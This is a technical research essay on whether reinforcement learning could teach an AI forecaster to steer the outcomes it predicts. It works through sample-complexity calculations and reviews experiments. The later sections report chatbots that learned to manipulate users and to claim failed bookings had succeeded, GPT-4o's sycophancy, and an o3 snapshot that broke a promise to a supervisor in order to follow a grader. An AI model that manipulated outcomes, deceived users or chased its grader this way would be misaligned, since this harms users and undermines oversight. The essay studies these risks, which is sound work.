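If no possible output has the trait, the covariance is zero. Soubki and colleagues likewise note that a trait no output displays can neither rise nor fall, even if it correlates with reward. This is the strictest form of the exploration gate. But the average in the formula runs over everything the model might write, not just what it wrote in training, so an update can raise ω for a lever that the developer never scored.

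Their main experiment shows how a habit can spread to cases where it does harm. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from "another person" in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. The runs were short, with 1,600 questions and eight responses to each. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test questions, because training had rewarded it for following hints in general, though never for following a wrong one.

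A forecaster could similarly learn to sound more certain on questions where certainty is rewarded, then do the same with an audience that responds only above a threshold. But the experiment doesn't show that a model will discover extremely rare behaviours during training. Hints appeared in every training question except in the control runs, so the model had constant opportunities to follow them.

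Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often makes rare outputs rarer. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training with checkable rewards made a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites two analyses from 2025 that found a narrower range of outputs after reinforcement learning. These findings agree with those of Wu and colleagues, whose trained models mostly became more reliable at problems the untrained models could already solve.

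If a forecaster's numbers narrow in the same way, they will cross distant thresholds far less often. Reducing the standard deviation from 6 points to 3 moves a threshold from 2.5 standard deviations away to 5, which makes crossings about 22,000 times rarer. However, the evidence for this narrowing comes mainly from reasoning problems, where researchers compared what a model could solve before and after training. A more direct test would build a forecasting environment with a way to influence the outcome that the model tries at a known low rate, then measure how long training takes to find it.

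### What can bring a distant lever within reach

An accurate forecaster can report close to a threshold because the event is likely. If the honest report in a bad week is 68 percent and the forecaster's reports have a spread of 3 points, a quarter of them cross 70 percent. The forecaster then gets plenty of evidence that crossing is rewarded, even if its reports on typical banks never come close to the threshold.

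The forecaster may be able to apply what it learns in the bad weeks to the others. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a learner whose reward is a narrow bell-shaped curve around a target. The reward gives the learner little guidance unless its output is already near the target, so a learner that can adjust only one constant improves slowly. A learner that can also use features of the task converges much faster, which the paper attributes to an "implicit curriculum". The shakiest banks could provide such a curriculum for a forecaster.

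Marginal influence can also close part of the gap. The gentle slope of 0.1 moved an honest report of 60 percent to 61.25 percent. If the same depositors also had a threshold at 70 percent and the reports had a spread of 3 points, reports would cross the threshold four times as often because of that move.

Random drift helps less with rare phrases. Training changes even phrases that have no effect on the score, because some happen to coincide with good outcomes, but most of these random changes to a phrase occur when it appears. In the softmax model, the typical drift in θ over a fixed number of updates is proportional to √(π(1 − π)) as long as π stays roughly constant. A phrase in 20 percent of forecasts therefore drifts about 40 times as far as a phrase in one forecast out of 10,000. The forecast's number can't drift far, because the accuracy term pulls it back.

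The starting model probably matters most. Making a lever ten times more likely at the start makes it take off ten times sooner, and pretraining on accounts of bank runs might do that. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" pattern with a simple model. If one phrase starts in 1 percent of forecasts and another in 0.1 percent but gains twice as much, the common phrase will take off about five times sooner. Once the common phrase dominates, the better phrase's growth depends only on how much more it gains than the common one.

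A model's initial performance may not show how quickly it will improve with training. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning examples used to prepare its model for reinforcement learning, making them shorter and less formulaic. The model's starting score for conversation quality stayed the same, but the score then rose much faster with the same training recipe. Two forecasters with equal Brier scores could likewise differ greatly in how soon they would find a way to influence outcomes.

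One general way of thinking might also lead a forecaster to many different ways of influencing the outcome. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivation" to mean a high-level feature inside the model that shapes its outputs, and argues that exploration determines which motivations are ever tested against the reward. A forecaster that sometimes considers how its readers will react could work out an effective sentence instead of having to produce one by chance.

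Varied training favours general strategies of this sort. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of computing power evenly over 100 audiences, a phrase that works on one audience is reinforced by a hundredth of the questions, while the habit of working out what each audience will do can be reinforced by all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model of *reward-seeking*, or reasoning about how to get a high reward. In that model, more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the runs where reward-seeking wins and those where it loses is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so the diversity needed grows roughly as a power of the strategy's initial rarity.

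Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. They verified it across several models and training set-ups. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause. For a forecaster, such measurements could show whether a habit of considering readers' reactions was spreading before any one way of influencing outcomes became common.

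The probability of one exact sentence can therefore badly understate the chance that a forecaster will try to influence the outcome. If a model's reasoning covers its readers' reactions in 1 percent of forecasts, and one time in ten this leads to wording that would influence the outcome, the model will use such wording in one forecast out of 1,000. Each particular wording could still be too rare to appear twice in any training run.

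## How much data a small influence needs

Training needs some exploration even to climb a smooth slope. A policy gradient learns by comparing reports, so the reports must vary, but they can all stay close to the usual one. The less they vary, the more forecasts it takes to distinguish the effect of the slope from luck.

### Counting the forecasts

The gently responding bank has an influence slope of 0.1, which gives a steering term of 0.02 at the honest report of 60 percent. Suppose the forecaster draws its reports from a normal distribution with mean m = 0.6 and standard deviation, or *width*, σ = 0.05. It publishes one report p per episode, and each report gets its own outcome. Each REINFORCE update contains the factor (p − m)/σ², and the average update equals the steering term, 0.02.

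Any single update is much noisier than that. After a report of 60 percent, the Brier score is −0.16 if the run happens and −0.36 if it doesn't, which is a standard deviation of about 0.098. Dividing by the width gives noise of 0.098/0.05 = 1.96 per episode, about a hundred times the signal. Averaging over N episodes divides the noise by √N, so the signal equals the noise after

(1.96/0.02)² ≈ 9,600 episodes

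and reaches two standard errors after four times as many, about 38,000.

These figures are too low because they leave out a second source of noise. A report of 65 percent scores better than a report of 60 percent if a run happens and worse if it doesn't, whether or not the report had any influence. This adds noise of about 1.70 per episode, for a total of 2.59. The signal then equals the noise after about 16,800 episodes and reaches two standard errors after about 67,000.

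For an honest report q, a small slope a and a width σ, the number of episodes at which signal equals noise is approximately

N ≈ (q(1 − q)/a²) × (1/σ² + 12/(2q − 1)²)

When the width is small, the first part in the second bracket dominates, and the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/(slope² × width²). Halving either the slope or the width requires four times as many forecasts. The forecaster's stake in the outcome cancels out of this part because a larger stake magnifies the steering signal and the luck equally. It doesn't cancel out of the second part, so steering is hard to learn near even odds. With the same slope and width, an honest report of 80 percent requires about 6,900 forecasts, and one of 52 percent requires about 200,000.

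The formula assumes normally distributed reports, independent outcomes, a forecaster that starts out honest and a baseline equal to the average score. Real training could easily be noisier. If the forecaster covered only this bank and published one forecast a week, 16,800 forecasts would take 323 years.

Correcting an honest mistake takes much less data. Suppose nobody reads the forecasts, and the forecaster reports 60 percent when the true probability is 65 percent. The accuracy term is 0.1, five times the steering term in the example. The signal therefore equals the noise 25 times sooner, after about 670 episodes (or about 400, counting only luck in the outcomes). For most of its early training, a forecaster with a little influence would therefore look much like a forecaster with no influence.

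Steep slopes need less data. For the bank with a slope of 0.6, where gradient ascent took the report to 100 percent, the signal equals the noise after fewer than 500 episodes.

### A push that acts from the first update

The steering term contributes to the average update from the beginning. After 16,800 episodes, its accumulated effect matches the typical effect of luck.

Suppose each step is so small that the mean report hardly moves. After 1,000 updates, the steady push adds up to 20 step sizes and the random wandering to about 82. After 16,800, both are about 336. After 67,000, the push is about 1,340 and the wandering about 670.

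With larger steps, the report can reach its biased value much sooner. With a step size of 0.001 and the width held at 5 points, the mean report over many training runs gets most of the way from 60 to 61.25 percent within about 2,000 forecasts. In any single run, the report keeps fluctuating around that value by about 4.6 points, so a developer who watched one run could not notice a shift of 1.25 points. The average of 1,000 runs would show it.

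Training on fewer forecasts than this count still biases the model. A developer who stops after 5,000 forecasts gets a model whose bias is probably smaller than its random error, but the bias has the same direction in every model trained this way.

### Slopes against thresholds

A threshold costs more than a slope once it is a few widths away. The push from rare crossings shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance, so the number of forecasts needed to see it above the noise grows as

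exp(d²/σ²)

where d is the distance from the mean report to the threshold. The table compares the two kinds of influence for a forecaster whose honest report is 60 percent. Each threshold adds 0.2 to the probability of a run when a report crosses it.

| Influence | Forecasts until signal equals noise, width 5 points | The same, width 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 0.1 | 16,800 | 45,600 |
| Slope of 0.01 | 1.7 million | 4.6 million |
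| Threshold at 70 percent | 900 | 100 million |
| Threshold at 75 percent | 86,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Threshold at 80 percent | 65 million | 3 × 10²⁸ |

At a width of 5 points, the forecaster would learn the threshold at 70 percent well before the slope of 0.1, because one report in 44 crosses the threshold and each crossing changes the event by much more than the slope does. The forecaster would learn the slope before the threshold at 75 percent, which only one report in 740 crosses. By the time the effect of the 75 percent threshold is as large as the noise, the forecaster has crossed it about 115 times.

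Halving the width means that learning the slope of 0.1 takes about 2.7 times as much data, and learning the threshold at 70 percent takes about 110,000 times as much. This is the strongest reason to treat the two kinds of influence differently. If a developer makes a forecaster's reports more consistent, a threshold can become impossible to learn in practice, while a slope can still be learned with a somewhat larger training run.

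The very large numbers at the bottom of the table depend on the thin tails of the normal distribution. A language model that usually reports about 60 percent but reports 80 percent once in 1,000 answers would cross the highest threshold far more often than the table assumes. The rows for slopes are less sensitive to such outliers.

### One habit, many questions

Because a language model uses the same parameters for every question, thousands of questions can all affect the same habit, such as slight overconfidence. The 16,800 forecasts could then each be about a different event, as long as their audiences respond in a similar way.

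That is a realistic amount of data. Ye and colleagues regenerated a set of news questions for one of their comparisons and trained on 52,183 of them. If these had been live questions, each had an honest answer of 60 percent, and readers had responded with a slope of 0.1, one pass through them would have brought the signal to about 1.8 standard errors.

Detecting a small influence depends on the number of separate outcomes. In the dated forecasting tasks that Ye and colleagues built, the average training event has 3.86 forecasts on different days but only one result. Sampling eight answers to a question and publishing one also gives at most one test of influence, because the seven unpublished answers had no effect on anyone.

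Training on outcomes can give a model the same habit across many subjects. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that after enough of this training, a model's forecasts may approach 0 or 100 percent, and suggests early stopping as one remedy. The warning draws on experiments by Turtel and colleagues that used questions already resolved, so the habit in those experiments was not one of steering outcomes.

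Pooling audiences whose slopes have opposite signs weakens steering, because positive slopes reward overconfidence and negative slopes reward underconfidence. If half the audiences have a slope of 0.1 and the other half a slope of −0.1, with everything else equal, their effects on a shared habit cancel. If the split is 60 to 40, the average slope is 0.02, and the count rises 25-fold to 420,000.

The positive and negative slopes cancel only while the model treats all questions alike. Suppose the positive slopes belong to questions about banks and the negative ones to questions about elections. A model that learns separately for each subject needs about 28,000 questions in total before the signal equals the noise for banks, and about 42,000 for elections. A language model should easily tell the two subjects apart, since a question's wording usually reveals its subject.

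Forecasts that nobody reads also dilute the signal. If only one forecast in ten has readers, the average slope falls to 0.01, and a model that applies the same habit to every question needs about 1.7 million questions. A model that could recognise the forecasts with readers would need about 168,000. Mixing harmless questions into the training data therefore slows steering much more when the model can't tell which forecasts have readers.

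### What the theory guarantees

Researchers looking for the performative optimum have studied the same problem under the name *sample complexity*, the amount of data a method needs to reach a given accuracy. The most useful parts of their work here are how the data requirement grows and what they assume about the audience.

Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, come closest to the calculation above. They study *zeroth-order* methods, which estimate a gradient only from observed scores. Like Chen and Huang, they compare two versions of a model, with its settings shifted a distance μ in opposite directions. One of their bounds on the squared error of the estimate, with d settings and m observations of each version, is

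3s²d/(2μ²m) + 3M²dμ²/4

where s is the noise in one observation and M limits how quickly the gradient can change. The first part comes from luck and grows as 1/μ², just as the forecaster's cost grows as the width shrinks. The second comes from curvature and grows with μ.

When decisions don't affect the data, a developer can test both versions against the same random events. Most of the random variation then cancels, so the difference between them can be as small as the developer likes. For example, a developer can score reports of 55 and 65 percent against the same outcome of a historical forecasting question. This works for accuracy, but it can't reveal influence, because each published report has to produce its own outcome.

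Methods that use one deployment at a time also need a lot of data because they rely on published reports. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses an update of this kind, which divides the loss by the size of the random shift, much as REINFORCE divides by the width. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) notes that earlier one-deployment methods have high variance, which may increase the number of samples they need.

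A model of the audience can save a great deal of data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proposed a method with two stages:

1. Deploy models with widely varied random settings, and use ordinary regression to estimate how the data shift in response.
2. Use this estimate to predict how well any other model would perform, and choose the best.

They tested it on a simulated bank whose applicants alter their details to get loans. With weak influence, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while a standard zeroth-order method had not fully converged after a million. With very strong influence, they couldn't get the zeroth-order method to reach useful accuracy.

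Much of that advantage depends on being free to vary the settings. For the gentle bank, a regression would still need about 9,600 forecasts before the estimated slope equalled its standard error if the reports had a width of 5 points, and about 600 if they had a width of 20 points. A forecaster that already understands its readers from pretraining might need hardly any new data, but ordinary policy-gradient training lacks both that knowledge and the wide variation.

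Miller and colleagues also prove that if the influence is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss, a problem has no misleading local peaks, so climbing the slope leads to the best report. The proof assumes a condition that linear responses satisfy. For the Brier score, their limit is an influence slope of ½, which is also where the forecaster's expected score stops having a peak between 0 and 1.

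*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) drops the requirement of a single peak. Its method assumes only a known limit on how quickly the data can change with the model. The learner sees the outcomes as well as its score, and the method uses them to calculate how any other report would have scored on those same outcomes.

This lets the method rule out untried reports. Suppose the newspaper knows that its influence slope is at most 0.1 and has learned that a report of 60 percent produces a run 60 percent of the time. A report of 100 percent could then raise the probability to at most 64 percent, so its average score would be no better than −0.36, compared with −0.24 for the honest report of 60 percent.

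The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the problem. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' bound, halving the remaining error takes up to 8 times as much data in one dimension and 4,096 times as much in ten. When forecasts don't influence outcomes, this exponential term disappears and only ordinary sampling error remains.

*Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2026) covers objectives that may have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The method smooths the kinks by averaging the objective over random shifts. For a problem with n settings, its way of drawing the shifts reduces the number of update steps from order n² to order n, but the total number of observations still grows as n².

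The table lists these results alongside one for reinforcement learning. In most rows, ε is the distance from the best achievable score, but in the Hikima and Takeda row it is the size of the remaining gradient.

| Method | Growth in data | Data needed if ε halves | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, two stages | 1/ε | 2 times | The data shift linearly with the settings |
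| Wang and colleagues, single-peaked problems | 1/ε² | 4 times | Limited slope, kinks allowed |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues, one dimension | 1/ε³ | 8 times | Known limit on the influence |
| Chen and Huang | about 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations | about 16 times | Smooth environment, strong bonus for variety |
| Hikima and Takeda | 1/ε⁵ or 1/ε⁶ | 32 or 64 times | Limited curvature |

Hamaguchi and colleagues obtain the same 1/ε⁵ for their own method. They list 1/ε⁴ for PerfGD, which learns from past deployments, but add that PerfGD may fail outright.

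The higher powers are consistent with the earlier count, where a signal half as large needed only four times the data. In Hikima and Takeda's general setting, a more accurate answer requires more update steps. It also requires smaller shifts, to limit the error from curvature, and smaller shifts give noisier estimates. With a straight-line response and the Brier score, the shifts don't need to shrink, because the expected score is a parabola and a wider spread of reports doesn't distort its gradient.

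None of these guarantees covers a sharp threshold in the audience's response, because they all assume a limit on how abruptly the environment or the objective can change. They are also of little use for models with billions of parameters, since the data required would grow with the square of that number and become impractically large. But a policy gradient varies the model's outputs, not each parameter separately. If only the published probability needs to vary, the amount of data needed in the one-dimensional case is probably a better guide to how quickly a model could become generally overconfident.

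Chen and Huang's assumption about variety is the hardest to take for granted. Their bonus keeps the probability of every action above a fixed floor at any policy that learning can settle on. Without something like this bonus, training tends to remove the variation that the method needs.

### Training narrows the answers

Researchers usually track variety with *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, includes the log of a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The guide describes a loop in which reinforcing the winning answers reduces variety, leaving fewer alternatives to try. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first generated word fell steadily and that answers became more alike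 in meaning and style.

Severe narrowing can also reduce performance. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studied models given different amounts of supervised training before reinforcement learning. In one heavily trained model, the chance that at least one of ten answers was correct fell from 52.7 to 17.6 percent between steps 50 and 200. The paper attributes this partly to groups in which every answer earned the same reward, since the update depends on reward differences within a group.

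These figures don't directly measure how widely a forecaster's reports vary. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) cautions that average word-level entropy mixes reasoning with formatting, and successes with failures, and doesn't measure the variety of whole answers. A model could give a different explanation every time and still report 60 percent, or it could repeat nearly the same reasoning and vary only the number.

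*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) measured the variation between repeated forecasts more directly, using three forecasts from a language model for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 4 percent of the variance was between repeated forecasts for the same response, so the standard deviation between repeats was about a fifth of the total. If a probability forecaster behaved in the same way and its reports had a total standard deviation of 25 points, its width would be the 5 points assumed above. This comparison is rough because the study's forecasts came from a different task and not from training on outcomes.

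An ordinary policy gradient compares a forecast with the model's usual forecast for the same question, so differences between questions don't make up for a lack of variation within each one. For example, forecasting 30 percent for one bank and 70 percent for another doesn't test whether either forecast influences its outcome.

If training reduced the width from 5 points to 1, the count for the slope of 0.1 would rise from 16,800 to about 247,000. The threshold at 70 percent would then be ten widths away and out of reach.

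The effect on the slope depends on how the model represents its choice of report. For the normally distributed forecaster, the width doesn't affect the average update to the mean. A narrower width only makes each update noisier and doesn't prevent the bias. If training adjusts the mean and the width with the same step size, on average the mean has moved halfway from 60 to 61.25 percent by the time the width has halved.

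A language model's word probabilities come from a softmax, so the training push toward a better-scoring report weakens as one report becomes much more likely than the others. Suppose the model reports either 55 or 65 percent. If it gives one of them 99 percent of the time, the push toward the better-scoring one is about 25 times weaker than if it gave each half the time. A model that learned to report honest numbers early in training could therefore stay close to them for a long time, even though a slightly exaggerated number would score better.

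Developers have their own reason to prevent narrowing, since it limits how much a model can improve, but so far they have no simple cure. *STARE* (2026) notes that sampling at a higher *temperature*, which makes unlikely words more common, only delays the loss of entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same, and adds that a fixed entropy term in the training objective isn't enough either. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists earlier explanations based on the update rule, the model's architecture and the training dynamics, then proposes that accumulated variance gradually degrades the distribution that training aims for.

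A better cure would help forecasters explore more kinds of reasoning and would probably make them more accurate. It would also keep their reports varied for longer, giving a small influence on readers more time to affect what the forecasters learn.

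## What experiments show about learners that find influence

Researchers have trained several kinds of system that could raise their scores by changing their own data or their users. Few of these systems were forecasters, and in the earliest experiments the benefit came after a delay. A delay can prevent a learner from finding its influence, whether that influence is smooth or has a threshold, so the earliest results apply to forecasts only if the effect of the delay is accounted for.

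### Influence that pays off later

Krueger and colleagues built two small environments, called "unit tests", to find out which training methods reveal a hidden incentive. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness at the next step. The learner's influence therefore depends on crossing a threshold. Crossing it adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error on average, and the reduction in error comes one step later.

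Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited the threshold, but *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, often did. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth of learners with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Selection used each learner's score on the last step of the interval, which includes any benefit from the step before. Learners exploited the threshold more often in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a successful outlier, and with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent.

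A learner could cross the threshold of 0.5 by chance, because each new random number pulls the prediction toward itself. The prediction would exceed 0.5 about once in three million steps at a learning rate of 0.01, but about 7 percent of the time at 0.1. Krueger and colleagues started their learning rates between 0.01 and 1, so many learners should have crossed regularly. An ordinary learner gained nothing from crossing, because gradient descent compared its prediction only with the current number and pulled it back toward zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, a prediction of 0.6 would fall below 0.5 after about nine steps, so selection had to act quickly to preserve it.

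The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so constant cooperation averages 0 per round and constant defection averages −0.5. The agent adjusts a single number that sets its probability of defecting. About two thirds of agents start with a probability between 27 and 73 percent, so they try both moves often from the beginning.

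When only the current reward counted, REINFORCE learned to defect. Adding population-based training often led to cooperation, again with large populations and short intervals. Krueger and colleagues then replaced the selection with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which allowed the total to include the benefit of an earlier move.

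Population-based training could produce cooperation even when it selected agents by their performance in a single round. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when selection happens.

Q-learning can pick up the same correlation without an outer layer. In one set of runs, 3 of 5 agents failed the test, with cooperation staying at around 80 to 90 percent. In the full set, 10 of 30 failed. Each of these agents began with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as its previous move. Without that start, every agent learned to defect.

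### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment comes closer to marginal influence. It simulates a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click, and the service puts that article at the top of the page. Each choice slightly raises that type of user's interest in similar articles. How often those users come back also depends on how much the top article interests them. Every recommendation therefore has some influence, so the network doesn't need to find a particular one that does.

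The user base typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training, which here selected the most accurate of 20 networks every ten steps, made both users' interests and the mix of users change faster. It also changed interests more overall.

The extra change appeared only among networks that were more than 60 percent accurate. Below that level, the selected networks changed their users less than ordinary ones did. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of strength here, because a narrower user base is easier to predict. Some networks may have passed 60 percent because their users had already changed.

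| Test | Shape of the influence | When the benefit arrives | Ordinary training | With population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random numbers | Threshold at 0.5 | Next step | Almost never exploits it | Often exploits it |
| Cooperation | Grows smoothly with the probability of cooperating | Next round | Defects | Often cooperates |
| News service | Small effect from every recommendation | Over many later steps | Users change as a side effect | Users change faster, and more at high accuracy |

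The delay explains why ordinary training didn't respond to the incentive in the first two tests. In the cooperation test, agents tried the rewarding move constantly and still didn't learn it, so lack of exploration can't have been the obstacle. In the prediction test, gradient descent wouldn't have accounted for even a smooth influence, because its update treated the outcome as fixed and left out the next step. The threshold probably made it harder for selection to find a good learner to copy, but Krueger and colleagues didn't test a version in which the randomness fell gradually, so the size of that effect is unknown.

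A forecaster trained by policy gradient doesn't face this delay, so the passing results of ordinary learners are little reassurance about forecasters. Those results are more relevant to influence through a reputation.

The same difference limits the remedy that Krueger and colleagues proposed. *Context swapping* moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefits from any reward it gives up. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the news service, swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users, perhaps because the copies became different and needed different recommendations. Swapping would come too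 late for a forecaster, because each report would already have affected its own score.

### Language models rewarded by their users

Later experiments with language models removed most of the delay. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation:

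- A user wants support for a harmful habit and rates the chatbot highly if it encourages them.
- A user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives better ratings later if they do.
- A user asks a political question and likes to hear agreement.

In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations per environment. Another language model played the user and rated the replies. Training then reinforced the ten best-rated conversations from each environment and discouraged the ten worst-rated.

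At the start, the model behaved well apart from some harmful advice and a high level of political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model learned to encourage gambling and theft, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to leave out the dangers of whatever the user was considering. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

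Over five rounds, the model would hold 800 conversations per environment. A reply with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in them, so training must have begun with useful replies that the model already gave occasionally. Williams and colleagues suggest that their training method, which explores only by random sampling, may be good at finding subtle ways to change harmless replies so that they get higher ratings.

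An attempt to filter the training data supports this. A second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour, so the chatbot trained only on borderline cases. It still learned to give clearly harmful replies consistently. The chatbot therefore didn't need to be rewarded for extreme replies to learn to give them. A forecaster whose usual range of reports gradually shifts upward could reach extreme ones in a similar way.

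The advice conversations were designed to make influence smooth. A language model estimated, on a five-point scale, how likely the user was to go ahead, and a smooth curve turned this estimate into a probability. A slightly more encouraging reply could therefore make the user slightly more likely to act. A false booking confirmation is more like all-or-nothing influence, and the trained model learned to use that too. But it had milder options in between, such as not mentioning the error, asking for more details or questioning whether the trip was a good idea. The experiment didn't include an all-or-nothing case without such intermediate steps, so it can't show how much they helped.

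One comparison suggests that a lower starting rate of harmful replies slows learning. In some runs, only certain users rewarded harmful replies, and the chatbot saw a note describing those users as gullible. It learned to target them even when they made up only 2 percent of all users. In later runs, half the users rewarded harmful replies, and the chatbot could identify them only by their favourite colour, which was red instead of blue. It learned to target these users faster than it had learned to target the ones described as gullible. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful with those users, so that it tried harmful replies less often.

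Delay also mattered here. Most of the training used conversations of one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues extended them to as many as ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

These results may overstate how much a forecaster would exaggerate. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and the ratings had no equivalent of the accuracy term that limits a forecaster's exaggeration.

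### The GPT-4o update

A similar reward contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o, a widely used model. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and how recent its information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

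That explanation resembles the balance between the two terms in a forecaster's gradient. A steady push toward pleasing users may have little visible effect while a stronger pull opposes it, and a large effect once that pull weakens. A small push can also be easy to measure at ChatGPT's scale, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts at 500 million users a week.

The change looked sudden to users because one version replaced another over about two days. OpenAI published no starting rate for the behaviour and no measurements from during training, so we can't tell from this case whether it grew gradually. It does show how a developer can miss this kind of problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. A developer that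 judged a forecaster only by its Brier score would have the same difficulty noticing steering, because successful steering improves the score.

### A growing habit of following the grader

In the experiments so far, learners mostly had to try a behaviour, or a milder version of it, before training could reinforce it. A model that works out which behaviour its training rewards could adopt that behaviour without trying it first. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to act on their beliefs about what training rewards.

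They studied four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each test, they made two copies of a snapshot and trained them further on thousands of invented documents:

1. The first copy read that the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's answers, prefers one style of code, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
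2. The second copy read the same claims with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference between them showed whose preference the model followed.

The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues repeated this with three features of coding style, and with users and European Union law as other parties.

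The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late snapshots. Behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was nearly steady on two of the four main evaluations, and smaller and less consistent on the other two.

The difference was larger in a test of honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The early snapshot broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 24 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

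Four snapshots are too few to rule out a jump between two of them, but the habit was already present in the earliest one. On tests designed to bring it out, the early and late snapshots both mentioned graders in about 30 percent of transcripts. Training therefore strengthened something the model already did often.

Training on a narrow exploit can also strengthen a model's general habit of shifting toward what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the version that had learned to cheat and 2 for the original.

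Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of this habit in newer models. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitoring found internal signs that the model was aware of being graded, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training.

None of these models could influence an outside event, so the results are only indirect evidence about steering. But they weaken the claim that a learner adopts a behaviour only after trying it and being rewarded. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise far less often after reading that the grader valued honesty, although nobody had rewarded that copy for keeping promises in the test. A forecaster with the same tendency might start using a method of influence after reading that it works, even if the method had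 never appeared in its training.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a forecaster by policy gradient while its forecasts affected the outcomes. Existing experiments each lack part of this set-up. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists forecasts' influence on outcomes among the field's risks and gives markets as its example.

Han and colleagues trained three small language models on live outcomes, but the forecasts had no way to affect the events. Training lasted eight days, with 500 questions a day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. About a third of the questions had no available answer when the system checked, which left roughly 2,600 outcomes. Even if the forecasts could have affected the events, the run would probably have been too short to reveal a gentle influence slope. With a slope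 of 0.1, honest reports of 60 percent and a width of 5 points, the steering signal would have been only about 0.4 times the noise.

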